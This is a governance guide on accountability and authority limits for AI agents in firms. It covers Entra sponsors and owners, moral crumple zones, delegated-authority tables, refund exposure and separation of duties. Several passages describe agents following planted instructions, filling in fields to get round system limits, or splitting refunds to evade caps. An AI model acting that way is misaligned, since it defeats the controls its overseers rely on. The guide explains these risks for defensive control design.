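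IMDA acknowledges that current authentication systems, which are generally designed for a single individual, don't work well for this kind of repeated delegation or for agents that serve several users with different permissions. Kurtz and Krawiecka call each handover between agents a potential accountability gap. Technical standards are still developing, but a firm can already require every temporary agent to carry a label that records its parent and task, and make the parent's named owner answer for everything its sub-agents do. Where the software can't record the parent, the firm can forbid sub-agents for that task.

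Microsoft does not let administrators give agent identities permission to create further agent identities, according to a preview version of its programming documentation. New identities come from a template that people control. The restriction stops an agent from adding accounts to the directory under its own identity, but a sub-agent that borrows its parent's credential doesn't need a new account.

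### How Entra Agent ID connects agents to people

Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's directory that deals with agents, is a useful working example because it turns the question of who answers for an agent into required and optional fields. Microsoft has made it generally available. The setup goes roughly as follows:

1. A developer, or a product such as Copilot Studio, creates a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent.
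2. The blueprint produces an identity for each agent. Disabling the blueprint later blocks all the agents made from it.
3. The creator, or the program creating the identity, names at least one sponsor. The system requires one for both the blueprint and each identity.
4. The firm may add a technical owner. If the agent also has a user account, which it might need for a mailbox or chat, the firm may add a manager.
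5. The agent receives access to particular systems, often with an expiry date that the sponsor must act on if the access is to continue.

The following table summarizes the three roles as Microsoft describes them, with a later correction to the sponsor's powers.

| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the firm still needs it | Runs the technical side | Places the agent in the reporting hierarchy |
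| Required | Yes | No | No |
| Who can hold it | People, including guests from outside the firm, and some kinds of group | People, including guests, and software accounts, but not groups | An individual user |
| Can | Disable the agent, delete it recoverably, change its sponsors, request access for it | Change settings and credentials, add owners and sponsors, disable, re-enable, restore or permanently delete the agent | Request access for the agent's user account and see the agent among their reports |
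| Cannot | Change its settings, re-enable it or restore it | Administer agents outside their assignment | Change or delete the agent |

COSO and Microsoft use "owner" for different roles. COSO's "named owner" is closest to Microsoft's sponsor, while Microsoft's owner is a technician. A firm that copies the "owner" column from Microsoft Entra into its register may therefore list an IT administrator as the person who answers for supplier payments.

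Until September 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that sponsors could enable agents as well as disable them. Under the corrected text, quoted in Entradiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to ask an owner or an administrator to recover it. This makes an agent easier to stop than to restart, which suits an agent that makes payments. If the head of accounts payable sees something odd, she can stop the invoice agent from her browser, and someone with technical knowledge then has to look at it before it resumes.

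The sponsor can stop the agent but cannot correct its instructions, and since the technical owner is optional, there may be nobody whose job is to correct them. The firm has to assign that job itself. For example, it could require a technical owner for every agent that changes financial records, and require that person to act on the sponsor's request within one working day.

When a user creates an agent identity through an application and names no sponsor, that user becomes the sponsor by default, unless they hold one of the agent administrator roles. Copilot Studio likewise makes the agent's owner its sponsor. The builder often knows the agent best, but may lack the authority to answer for it. For example, a junior clerk who builds a payment agent would fill the required sponsor field without having any authority over payments. The firm would do better to choose the sponsor deliberately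 before the agent goes live.

### Groups as sponsors

Microsoft lets a firm name a group as sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. The main argument for this is continuity. If "accounts payable managers" is a group that updates automatically from personnel records, a new manager gains the right to stop the agent on her first day, and a departing one loses it without anyone having to remember to update the agent's sponsors. And if the agent starts paying a fraudster while one member is away, another can disable it.

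A group cannot explain itself to an auditor. If 12 managers receive a notice that an agent's access will expire in two weeks, each can reasonably assume that someone closer to the agent will deal with it, or one can extend the access without reviewing it because the notice was annoying. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent identity, including up to five groups, but it does not allow groups as technical owners. Its governance overview describes sponsors as accountable human users, which fits an individual better than a group.

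The manufacturer can give a group the power to stop the agent and still name one person in the register as its owner. In Entra, it would list the head of accounts payable as a sponsor, add the group as a second sponsor, and record that the group is there for emergencies.

The firm should be equally careful about naming outsiders as sponsors. Microsoft allows this, so a consultant who built an agent could remain the person accountable for it after their contract ends.

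### Dividing the work while one person answers

Running an agent takes several kinds of knowledge, and the named owner will rarely have all of them. COSO's principle 3, which covers structure, authority and responsibility, is the basis for dividing the work. Emett and colleagues apply it by asking for a responsibility chart that covers the parts of the system that shape its output, such as its written instructions, the data it retrieves and the rules that transform that data. They suggest the common RACI format, which records who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform.

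A chart for the invoice agent could look like this:

| What can change | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | IT automation team | Head of accounts payable | Risk team | Batch supervisor |
| Rules for matching invoice numbers | IT automation team | Head of accounts payable | Invoice clerks | Treasury |
| Supplier and order records | Purchasing clerks | Head of purchasing | Head of accounts payable | IT automation team |
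| The agent's credential | Security analyst | Head of IT security | IT automation team | Head of accounts payable |
| Move to a new model version | IT automation team | Head of accounts payable | Head of IT security | Batch supervisor |

Each row has only one accountable person. The row on matching rules would have helped with the duplicate payment, because the person accountable for how "INV-0417" and "417" are treated would understand suppliers' habits and could order a change. The head of purchasing answers for the quality of the supplier records, but the head of accounts payable still has to decide whether they are good enough for an agent to rely on, and to stop the agent if they aren't.

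According to IMDA, PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports, and divides the duties for this system among four parties. A use case owner confirms that the business needs the system, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it properly. A technology risk team advises on security, compliance and access. The AI Factory, PwC's internal development team, designs and maintains the system and watches for model changes so that users don't have to. The specialists who use the drafts check their accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on them.

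The division is clear, but it depends heavily on those specialists. A consultant who reads a draft section knows the subject and can rewrite a bad paragraph before it does damage. The manufacturer's closest equivalent is a supervisor who looks at 300 lines a day. If the firm copied PwC's four roles, it would assign the final check to someone who can't perform it. IMDA's account also doesn't explicitly give the use case owner the power to shut the system down, which matters less for drafts than it would for payments.

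### What an owner needs

Naming a person in a register changes little unless that person can act on what happens. At minimum, the person needs the authority to stop the agent without asking permission. But if the invoice agent is the only way the manufacturer can pay its suppliers, the head of accounts payable will hesitate to pause it over a suspicion, because certain late payments will look worse than a possible error. A fallback, such as two clerks who can still process urgent invoices by hand, makes her authority usable. The firm can test the arrangement by pausing the agent for a morning twice a year.

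She also needs the authority to get it changed, as Emett and colleagues recommend. She effectively loses that authority if the technical team puts her request at the bottom of a six-month queue.

She has to receive information without asking for it. For the invoice agent, that would include the monthly number of duplicates, supplier complaints, and advance notice of any change to its model, instructions or data. A large log that only engineers can read is not enough. She needs to know, for example, that duplicates rose from two in March to nine in April, and that the vendor updated the model on 4 April.

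Firms can easily overlook the time an owner needs, because adding a name to another register entry is quick. Suppose proper oversight of one agent takes an owner 90 minutes a month. Four agents take six hours, which a busy manager can probably find. Forty agents take 60 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work every month, so the register names an owner for agents that aren't being properly overseen. A firm can limit the number of agents per owner, or give owners of many agents fewer other duties.

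The person named also needs the competence to own the agent. "Assigning ownership without capability invites failure," Emett and colleagues write under principle 4. They want managers to be able to interpret measures of a model's performance and engineers to learn secure prompting and change control. The head of accounts payable has to understand that 200 correct test invoices don't prove that the agent will handle the next one correctly, and she should be able to recognize a failure in her own process. She doesn't have to know how a language model works internally.

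### Blame without control

Naming a person can also put the blame on someone who had limited control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Elish argues that focusing on the pilots' errors hides how automation had shaped the situation they faced.

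At the manufacturer, the supervisor who approves the daily batch is most at risk of blame. Her approval is on the duplicate payment, so an investigator can easily conclude that she caused it. If the firm named her as the agent's owner for that reason, she would answer for matching rules she didn't write, and the managers who gave her 300 lines a day would escape attention. The next duplicate would get through in the same way, even though the quick investigation, named culprit and refresher course on careful review might look like good discipline inside the firm.

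Naming one owner is usually better than treating the agent as a shared responsibility. After the duplicate payment, nobody involved had a reason to fix the matching rule, as a named owner would have. An owner also has a reason to object beforehand and can refuse to accept the agent until the firm gives her the reports and powers she needs, whereas no one makes that demand on behalf of a committee.

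Elish's argument is therefore more useful for testing the choice of owner than for arguing against having one. The manufacturer can list the failures it considers plausible and ask what the proposed owner could have done about each. The head of accounts payable can prevent many duplicates by having the matching rule changed. But if only IT security controls the agent's permissions, she can do little about a hidden instruction that alters bank details. Either she should get a say over those permissions, or the head of IT security should answer for that risk. If a vendor can change the model without notice, neither of them has much control, and the executive who accepted those terms should answer for the consequences. Elish's evidence is a small set of case histories, which show how misplaced blame arises but not how often it happens in offices.

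### Two legal models of individual duty

The law has dealt with the same problem in finance. The UK's Senior Managers regime began in 2016 for banks and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. People in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager in charge of that area if it proves that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that plan before it took effect.

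The reasonable-steps requirement offers some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone, because a bad outcome alone isn't enough for a penalty. But in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 after the bank's disastrous move to a new IT system in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly managed and supervised a key supplier, and it could penalize him for that without showing that he caused the technical fault himself.

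Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to organizations that use AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing consumers' creditworthiness. They must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An owner needs much the same things, and the requirement forbids a firm from giving the job to a reviewer who lacks authority. But the duty belongs to the organization. Article 26 doesn't require a public statement of one executive's responsibilities, and it doesn't make the person doing the oversight personally liable for the organization's breach.

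These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The August 2026 date that Kurtz and Krawiecka give is no longer correct.

Neither law would normally cover the manufacturer's invoice agent, since the firm is not a financial institution and matching invoices isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The firm can still follow the British regime by writing down what each owner answers for and judging owners by whether they took reasonable steps. It can also follow Article 26 by checking that people have the competence, authority and support they need before giving them the job.

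### A register entry and a resignation

Here is a complete entry for the invoice agent. All names, dates and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and identity | Invoice-matching agent, AP-AGENT-01, which shares its credential with no other agent |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices with orders and deliveries, enter them and propose payments |
| Out of scope | Changing supplier records and releasing money |
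| Acts for | Itself when an invoice arrives, or a named treasury user who asks to reschedule a payment |
| Sub-agents | Allowed for invoices over 50 pages, with the parent and task on record |
| Named owner | Ruth Hagen, head of accounts payable (Entra sponsor) |
| Technical owner | Paul Stenning, IT automation (Entra owner) |
| Successor | Martin Boyle, financial controller, who accepted on 12 January 2026 |
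| Who can stop it | Hagen, Boyle, Stenning and the accounts payable managers' group |
| Fallback | Two clerks process urgent invoices by hand |
| Owner's information | Monthly duplicates and complaints, and five days' notice of changes |
| Model and instructions | Vendor's model, version on record, and instruction set 14 |
| Permissions | Separate schedule, with access expiring on 31 December 2026 |
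| Last review | 14 September 2026, when Hagen confirmed that the firm still needs the agent |

Hagen resigns on 1 October, and her last day is 30 October. If the firm does nothing about the agent, what happens next depends on how it has set up Entra, and Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. Its governance overview states that sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* also describes an automatic transfer, but warns that without further setup it happens silently, so the new sponsor may not know about it. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to the workflow for people who move or leave. According to *Configure the arguments for built-in Lifecycle Workflows tasks*, this task works only if the departing person has a manager on record. A firm that relies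 on the transfer should try it with a test account first.

Suppose the sponsorship passes silently to the finance director on 31 October, though he has never looked at the agent. In November, a large supplier changes its numbering format, and duplicates rise from two a month to 19. The monthly report still goes to Hagen's closed mailbox. The batch supervisor notices the problem and checks the register for someone who can change the matching rule, but it still lists Hagen. IT tells her the finance director is the sponsor. He says he never agreed to take on an invoice agent. The firm has an accountability gap even though everyone can see the sponsor field in Entra.

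If Hagen had no manager on record and the transfer failed, the agent would keep running under the name of a former employee. The warning that its access was about to expire would go to her, and nobody would respond. On 31 December its access would end and it would stop working, leaving a backlog of unpaid invoices in January. An expiry date is a crude safeguard, but it eventually forces someone to notice that the agent has no owner.

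Microsoft has been adding better controls. At an event discussion hosted by Microsoft (2026) in May, a member of its staff said that periodic reviews of whether agents are still needed and owned were "handled manually". Entradiff has since listed preview policies that let a firm require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. Another preview policy warns owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This policy will remove abandoned agents, but it won't flag the invoice agent, which works every day.

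The manufacturer can handle the resignation better by starting the handover when Hagen gives notice. On 1 October, HR's leaver checklist lists every agent in her name. Boyle becomes the interim owner that week, and Stenning updates the sponsor in Entra and redirects the monthly report. Hagen shows Boyle the last three reports, the agent's instructions and the problems she knows about, including the suppliers whose invoice numbers cause trouble. Boyle pauses the agent once to confirm that he can, and Stenning restarts it. Boyle then signs the entry. HR should run the same checklist when an owner changes jobs inside the firm, since a promoted manager may lose authority over a process while her name stays on its agents.

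If Boyle has also left, or refuses because he already answers for too many agents, the finance director has until 30 October to find someone else. If nobody has accepted by then, Stenning disables the agent, and the two clerks handle the urgent invoices until someone with authority over supplier payments agrees to answer for it.

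## Setting the agent's role and the limits of its authority

The register entry for the manufacturer's invoice agent refers to a separate schedule of permissions. The firm needs this schedule because the agent can usually do much more than the firm wants. For example, its login for entering invoices may also let it edit supplier records. A clerk with the same login would probably know that editing supplier records is someone else's job. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* points out that people respect such boundaries because of rules, professional norms and their own accountability. Automated systems without explicit controls act to the limit of what they can do.

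### Writing the role

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a written authorization for each agent in each workflow. The authorization sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and a conditional action has to pass a checkpoint before the agent takes it. David Lee Kuo Chuen, a professor at Singapore University of Social Sciences, told INTHEBLACK, CPA Australia's magazine, that each finance agent needs an identity, a human sponsor, a permitted purpose, a financial limit, approved tools, an expiry date and a way to revoke its authority.

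For the invoice agent, the role could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the role | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices with orders and deliveries, enter them and propose payments |
| Data it may read | The invoice mailbox, open orders, delivery records, and supplier names and numbers |
| Permitted | Enter an invoice that matches an order and add it to the next payment batch |
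| Conditional | Enter an invoice that has no order, once a clerk agrees |
| Forbidden | Change supplier records, release money or send email outside the firm |
| Amounts | $10,000 per invoice, $25,000 per supplier per week and $400,000 per day in total |
| Duration | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
| Stops when | It reaches the daily total, more than 5 percent of an hour's invoices fail to match, or anyone with the right to stop it does so |

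The agent's purpose has to be narrow enough to rule some actions out. "Help accounts payable run smoothly" would cover almost anything, including a change to a supplier's bank details. The conditions for stopping should be things a computer can measure, because "stop if something looks wrong" relies on the agent's judgment, which may be what has failed. The firm also has to decide what happens to work left unfinished when the agent stops, such as an invoice it has entered but not yet scheduled for payment.

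No list of actions will be complete. IMDA advises firms to deny by default any new action that no approval policy covers. This will sometimes block a harmless action, but the owner then finds out about it and can add it to the role.

The authorization covers one workflow. The World Economic Forum ties each authorization to particular users, systems and data, so the manufacturer needs a second one if it later wants the same agent to process employees' expense claims. Those claims contain personal information and have no purchase orders to match them against.

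The firm can record these roles in its agent register. The security writer Lenny Zeltser warns in *Security Autonomy Matrix* that a team that doesn't record what its agents may do in one place has to reconstruct it from tool settings and operating manuals.

### Adding agents to the table of delegated authority

Most firms of any size have a table that lists who may commit the firm to what. CFO Magazine's *The Blue Coat and the Red Tie* describes agents as the biggest change to delegated authority since the corporate credit card. The manufacturer can add the agent as another row, again with invented limits:

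| | Enter an invoice | Approve a payment | Change a supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Up to $10,000, with a matching order | No | No |
| Batch supervisor | No | Up to $10,000 | No |
| Head of accounts payable | No | Up to $50,000 | No |
| Finance director | No | Any amount | No |
| Purchasing clerk | No | No | Yes, after calling the supplier |

The main rule for filling in the agent's row is that nobody can give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA states this as a rule of thumb and adds that the firm should clearly record each delegation. If the manufacturer ever let an agent approve payments, neither the batch supervisor nor Paul Stenning, the agent's technical owner in IT, could authorize it to approve a $25,000 payment. Stenning's administrator login may let him grant any permission in the accounting system, but he has no authority to spend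 the firm's money on supplies. He should change the agent's limits only when someone with that authority has signed for the change.

To apply this rule, the agent's row needs a limit on the total amount it can approve as well as a limit per payment. Suppose the supervisor can properly consider 100 payments a day. Her $10,000 limit then lets her commit the firm to at most $1 million a day, though she would rarely come close. An agent with the same limit could approve 5,000 payments a day, committing the firm to as much as $50 million.

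The rule also applies when someone gives the agent a task. Suppose a treasury analyst has no right to see what the firm pays for steel, but the invoice agent can read every order. If she asks the agent and it answers, she has used its access to see prices she isn't allowed to see. To prevent this, while the agent works for her, it should have only the permissions that they both hold. The World Economic Forum applies the same principle between agents, so that an agent coordinating others cannot pass on authority it lacks.

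In a chain of agents, most need very little authority. In an example from O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That*, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent, which executes it. Only the banking agent needs authority over the bank account. The bookkeeping agent needs only confirmation that the request came from an authorized payer. O'Reilly warns that current agent software makes these limits hard to enforce. Separation of duties covers whether the same party can safely hold two permissions.

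A delegation should also end when the person who made it loses the authority to make it. When Ruth Hagen leaves accounts payable, Martin Boyle should sign the invoice agent's limits again or lower them, since he is now the one delegating.

### Deciding how much the agent may do alone

An agent's authority is the range of actions it can take, and its autonomy is how much it decides for itself which actions to take and how. An agent that can release payments but must follow a fixed procedure has a lot of authority and little autonomy. IMDA assesses the risk of a use by how likely a failure is and how bad it would be.

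The severity of harm depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo what it does. The likelihood of harm rises with the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. Exposure to outside systems increases both, because an agent that reads the web or strangers' email may encounter planted instructions, and an agent that can send data out can leak it.

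Because of these factors, the same agent can need different limits for different tasks. The invoice agent can safely match an invoice to an order on its own, since a clerk can reverse a wrong match before payment. An email disputing a supplier's bill needs more care because nobody can take it back.

IMDA's framework includes cases from three companies that have applied such limits. The cases are the companies' own accounts, and none includes figures on how often the agent made mistakes. Two of the companies, Dayos and Terminal 3, sell the kind of technology they describe.

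Dayos, an enterprise automation company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. It first scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether the firm could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

- **60 percent of tickets:** the agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries without an engineer. It proposes a solution, the user confirms or objects, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
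- **30 percent:** the agent diagnoses problems such as failed connections between systems or errors in the chart of accounts, the list of categories in a ledger. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before anything happens.
- **10 percent:** the agent does not touch security changes, changes to permissions or the release of software into live use.

Dayos calls everything in the first tier fully reversible, which seems too generous. IT staff can reset a password again, but if the first reset went to an impostor, they can't undo what the impostor read. Asking the user to confirm doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one who confirms. A firm that copies these tiers should ask whether it can reverse the consequences of a change as well as the change itself. It should also define its categories carefully, since an "access request" in the lowest tier and a "permission modification"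 in the highest can be the same change.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, their data and the amount of human oversight. The level determines how much review an agent needs before it can start. Lower-level agents go through a light process, middle-level agents go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment, and higher-level agents go to its technical architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD doesn't consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels, so it is building a layer that enforces its policies while agents run. It intends to have this in place before it allows more autonomy. It treats agents inside vendors' products separately and by default confines them to those products.

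MSD's approach lets reviewers focus on the agents that need review, while Dayos's sets what one agent may do with each request. A firm with many agents will probably want both. If the manufacturer assigned its invoice agent a single level, it would have to treat a routine match and a disputed bill the same way.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a digitally signed authorization that covers only that cycle. The authorization specifies which employees' records the agent can use, the government contribution rates, the rules for expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, which equals base salaries plus a margin. If, hypothetically, base salaries were $1 million and the margin were 5 percent, the agent could transfer at most $1.05 million.

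A protected area of the hardware checks every action against the authorization and blocks any that fall outside it. It also hides salaries and bank details from the agent, which sees only reference codes and the reasons for any flags. An attacker who manipulates the agent therefore can't extract bank details from it.

For other firms, the authorization's most useful feature is that it expires each month. It can't stay in force for a year after it's needed, and the director has to think about the ceiling every month. But the ceiling doesn't stop every error. If $40,000 goes to the wrong employee, the total stays the same. And if the director signs for the wrong contribution rate, the hardware will enforce it.

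### Limits in the system and instructions in a prompt

A firm has two ways to try to stop the invoice agent from entering a $60,000 invoice. It can write "never enter an invoice above $10,000" in the agent's prompt, the instructions the model reads before it starts work. Or it can set the accounting system to reject any entry above $10,000 from the agent's account.

The prompt only influences what the model is likely to do. The model may give the instruction too little weight in a long task, or follow a planted instruction that contradicts it. The accounting system compares two numbers and gives the same result every time, whatever text the agent has read. IMDA therefore prefers limits enforced by the system, especially for riskier actions, and notes that users also tend to write prompts inconsistently. The World Economic Forum wants the firm to identify the technical control that enforces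 each limit in an agent's role. In *Agentic FinOps*, Oliver (2026) reports that technology spending managers who have made progress with agents also set limits through policy rather than prompts.

In July 2026, Singapore's central bank and a group of financial firms published SAFR, a proposed design for such controls. Software outside the agent compares each proposed action with the firm's rulebook before anything happens. The software then denies the action, escalates it, executes it automatically or observes it, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* (2026). The design is not a regulatory requirement, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it doesn't indicate what future guidance will require.

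Prompts are still useful where nobody can write a precise rule. A fixed rule can't easily determine whether a reply to an angry customer is polite, so the firm has to rely on instructions, perhaps with a second model to check the reply. IMDA accepts model-based safeguards for risks of this kind, such as harmful content.

System limits can also fail if the agent can change the data they depend on. Suppose a shop's payment system allows a refund only when a field marked "item returned" contains "yes". If the agent can fill in that field, a mistaken or manipulated agent could enter "yes" for an item that was never returned, and the system would allow the refund. The shop should have the warehouse scanner fill in the field instead.

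Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to limit because they can click any button that a person with the same login could click. Lee told INTHEBLACK that ordinary access controls may not be enough for these agents. Lee recommended an isolated environment with a list of approved sites, session logs, approval of individual actions where needed, and alerts when the agent goes outside its mandate.

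### How much a refund agent can lose

Limits on amounts are easy to set badly, because a small number can look safe. Suppose an online shop lets an agent refund up to $200 at a time. The agent can issue 300 refunds an hour, and if it goes wrong overnight, nobody will notice for eight hours. All these figures are invented. The most the shop can lose is the cap per refund times the hourly rate times the hours before someone stops the agent:

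$$\$200 \times 300 \times 8 = \$480{,}000$$

The manager who approved the $200 cap probably didn't think she was putting $480,000 at risk. BCG warns that an agent could repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it, and here it could do so 2,400 times.

The shop can reduce any of the three numbers. A limit of 30 refunds an hour would cut the exposure to $48,000, and an alarm that woke someone within an hour would cut it to $60,000 at the original speed. But a $10,000 cap on total daily refunds limits the loss directly. At full speed, the agent would reach the cap after 50 refunds, or ten minutes, and then stop. The cap should apply to any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight and the fault begins at 10 p.m., the agent can pay out $10,000 before midnight and another $10,000 after.

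Once the agent reaches its daily cap, honest customers have to wait for refunds. If the shop normally refunds $6,000 a day, a $10,000 cap leaves room for a busy day. After the holidays, when returns might triple, someone with the authority to raise the cap should do so for a fixed period.

An agent can also get around the cap on each refund by splitting a large refund into smaller ones. If a customer asks for $900 and the payment system rejects it as above $200, the agent can issue four refunds of $200 and one of $100. Employees have long split purchases in this way to avoid needing a manager's signature. An agent may do it without intending to deceive anyone, because it has a goal to reach and smaller amounts go through. A supplier could similarly split a $24,000 bill to the manufacturer into three $8,000 invoices, each within the batch supervisor's limit.

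The remedy is to add up payments that belong together. The shop needs several limits, because each leaves something open:

| Limit | Stops | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per refund | One large refund | The same sum in several parts |
| $200 per order, over its lifetime | Splitting a refund on one order | Small refunds on many orders |
| $10,000 in any 24 hours | A fault that runs all night | A steady loss below the cap |
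| A monthly comparison of refunds with returned goods | A steady loss, after some weeks | Losses before the comparison |

The daily cap has to apply to all copies of the agent together. If the shop adds four copies for the holiday season and each has its own $10,000 cap, the exposure rises to $50,000 a day without anyone changing a limit.

The World Economic Forum also suggests spending caps and rate limits to control the agent's own running costs. An agent that gets stuck and calls a paid service all night can run up a large bill even if it never issues a refund.

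### How authority grows

An agent's limits can become much looser within a year, even if a firm sets them carefully. According to BCG, firms give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities as a natural next step, and these upgrades may not trigger a full review. TechNation lists "privilege creep" among the risks covered by the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies.

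In a hypothetical example, the invoice agent starts in January with permission to enter invoices and propose payments. In March, purchasing asks for help with outdated phone numbers, so IT lets the agent edit supplier records. The accounting system has only one permission for the whole record, so the agent can also change suppliers' bank account numbers. In May, the batch supervisor goes on holiday, and her replacement lets the agent approve invoices under $500 by itself. In July, a project manager raises that limit to $5,000 to clear a backlog, and nobody lowers it afterward.

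By August the agent can change a supplier's bank details and approve a $5,000 payment to the new account. Three people each made sensible decisions in a few minutes, but none approved that combination. Hagen, who owns the agent, would have refused it. Nothing looks wrong from inside the firm because each change has a ticket and a reason, and the backlog is gone.

An agent's authority can also grow without any change to its permissions. A software update may add functions to a system the agent already uses, or someone may edit its prompt from "ask a clerk if the match is uncertain" to "use your judgment". IMDA recommends that firms define what triggers a review, including model updates, new tools, changes in the business and odd behavior. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full review for changes to the model or the agent's autonomy. However,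 a firm should judge a change by its effect, because even a short prompt edit like the one above would change the agent's autonomy.

The reviewer should compare the agent's current permissions with the role its owner originally signed, because gradual growth looks small from month to month. The reviewer should take the current permissions from the live systems, since the schedule may be out of date.

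Giving an agent more authority over time is sometimes justified. The World Economic Forum recommends deciding in advance what evidence an agent must produce before its authority increases, and recording a new approval when it does. Bryan Sng, co-founder of an AI accounting company, told INTHEBLACK that firms should reduce oversight when they have evidence of reliability, "not just because three months have passed".

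Managers need more evidence than most of them would guess. If a reviewer checks *n* typical refunds and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 600 correct refunds, the shop can conclude only that the agent probably gets fewer than one in 200 wrong.

Those 600 refunds were also all below $200, so they are weak evidence for raising the cap to $500. Larger claims may involve different products and attract more fraud. The shop could first let the agent propose refunds between $200 and $500 while a person decides each one, and count how often the two disagree. If they rarely do, the manager who owns the agent can sign for the higher cap with an expiry date, after which it returns to $200 unless she signs again.

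## Separating duties when agents do the work

A firm can let an agent either change suppliers' bank details or approve small payments, as long as someone else handles the other task. The invoice agent whose permissions grew between January and August could do both, so one mistake or fraudulent email could send money to the wrong account with nobody else involved. Firms prevent this among staff by separating duties.

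### The rule and the evidence for it

The classic rule separates four kinds of work. Authorizing means approving a transaction, such as a payment. Custody means control of the asset itself, such as the power to send money from the bank account. Recording means entering the transaction in the books, and reconciling means comparing the books with an outside record, such as the bank statement.

A clerk with custody of the bank account could steal $8,000, but the gap would show when someone compared the statement with the ledger. If she also kept the ledger, she could enter a false supplier payment to explain the gap. If she reconciled the two as well, nobody else would have a reason to look.

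There is less direct evidence that separating duties reduces fraud than the rule's reputation suggests. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes what it believes is the largest study of fraud by people against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The study compares losses at organizations with and without each of 18 controls, but separation of duties is not one of them.

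The report does contain indirect evidence. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33 percent of cases, an override of existing controls in 19 percent, and a lack of management review in 18 percent. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two people, and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily. That fits the idea behind separating duties, which is to force a thief to find an accomplice. But the losses may be larger because large thefts take more people, and many thieves do find accomplices, since 49 percent of the cases involved at least two people.

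The sample also leaves out every fraud that separation prevented, because there was nothing to investigate. The case for separating duties therefore rests mostly on reasoning, which applies to honest mistakes as well as theft.

### Rules that software can enforce

Computer scientists have turned the rule into exact definitions. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, start from a sensitive task with several steps and require at least *k* different users to complete it. They take their example from a 1987 paper on commercial security by Clark and Wilson, in which buying goods has four steps:

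1. Order the goods and record the order.
2. Record the invoice and check it against the order.
3. Check that the goods arrived and match the invoice.
4. Authorize the payment.

A firm could require at least three people across the four steps and forbid whoever places the order from authorizing the payment. One person could still do steps 1 and 2, so the firm wouldn't need four people for every purchase.

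**Static separation** enforces this through permissions. If *P* is the set of permissions the task needs, and perm(*u*) is the set that user *u* holds, then no group *G* of *k* − 1 users may have all of *P* between them:

$$P \not\subseteq \bigcup_{u \in G} \mathrm{perm}(u) \quad \text{for every } G \text{ with } |G| = k-1$$

With *k* = 2, no single user can complete the task. With *k* = 3, no pair can.

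**Dynamic separation** uses the history of each transaction instead. A clerk may enter some invoices and approve others, but never approve one she entered. This suits small teams, where people have to cover for one another. Nash and Poland gave a real commercial example of such a policy and argued that systems could implement it efficiently.

The static version has a loophole. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user called Bob orders some goods, loses his permission to order, and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An employee would have to change jobs to do this, but an agent could do it within a minute if the firm's software grants permissions for one step at a time and withdraws them after each step. Short-lived permissions are otherwise good security, but the firm also needs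 to keep a transaction history.

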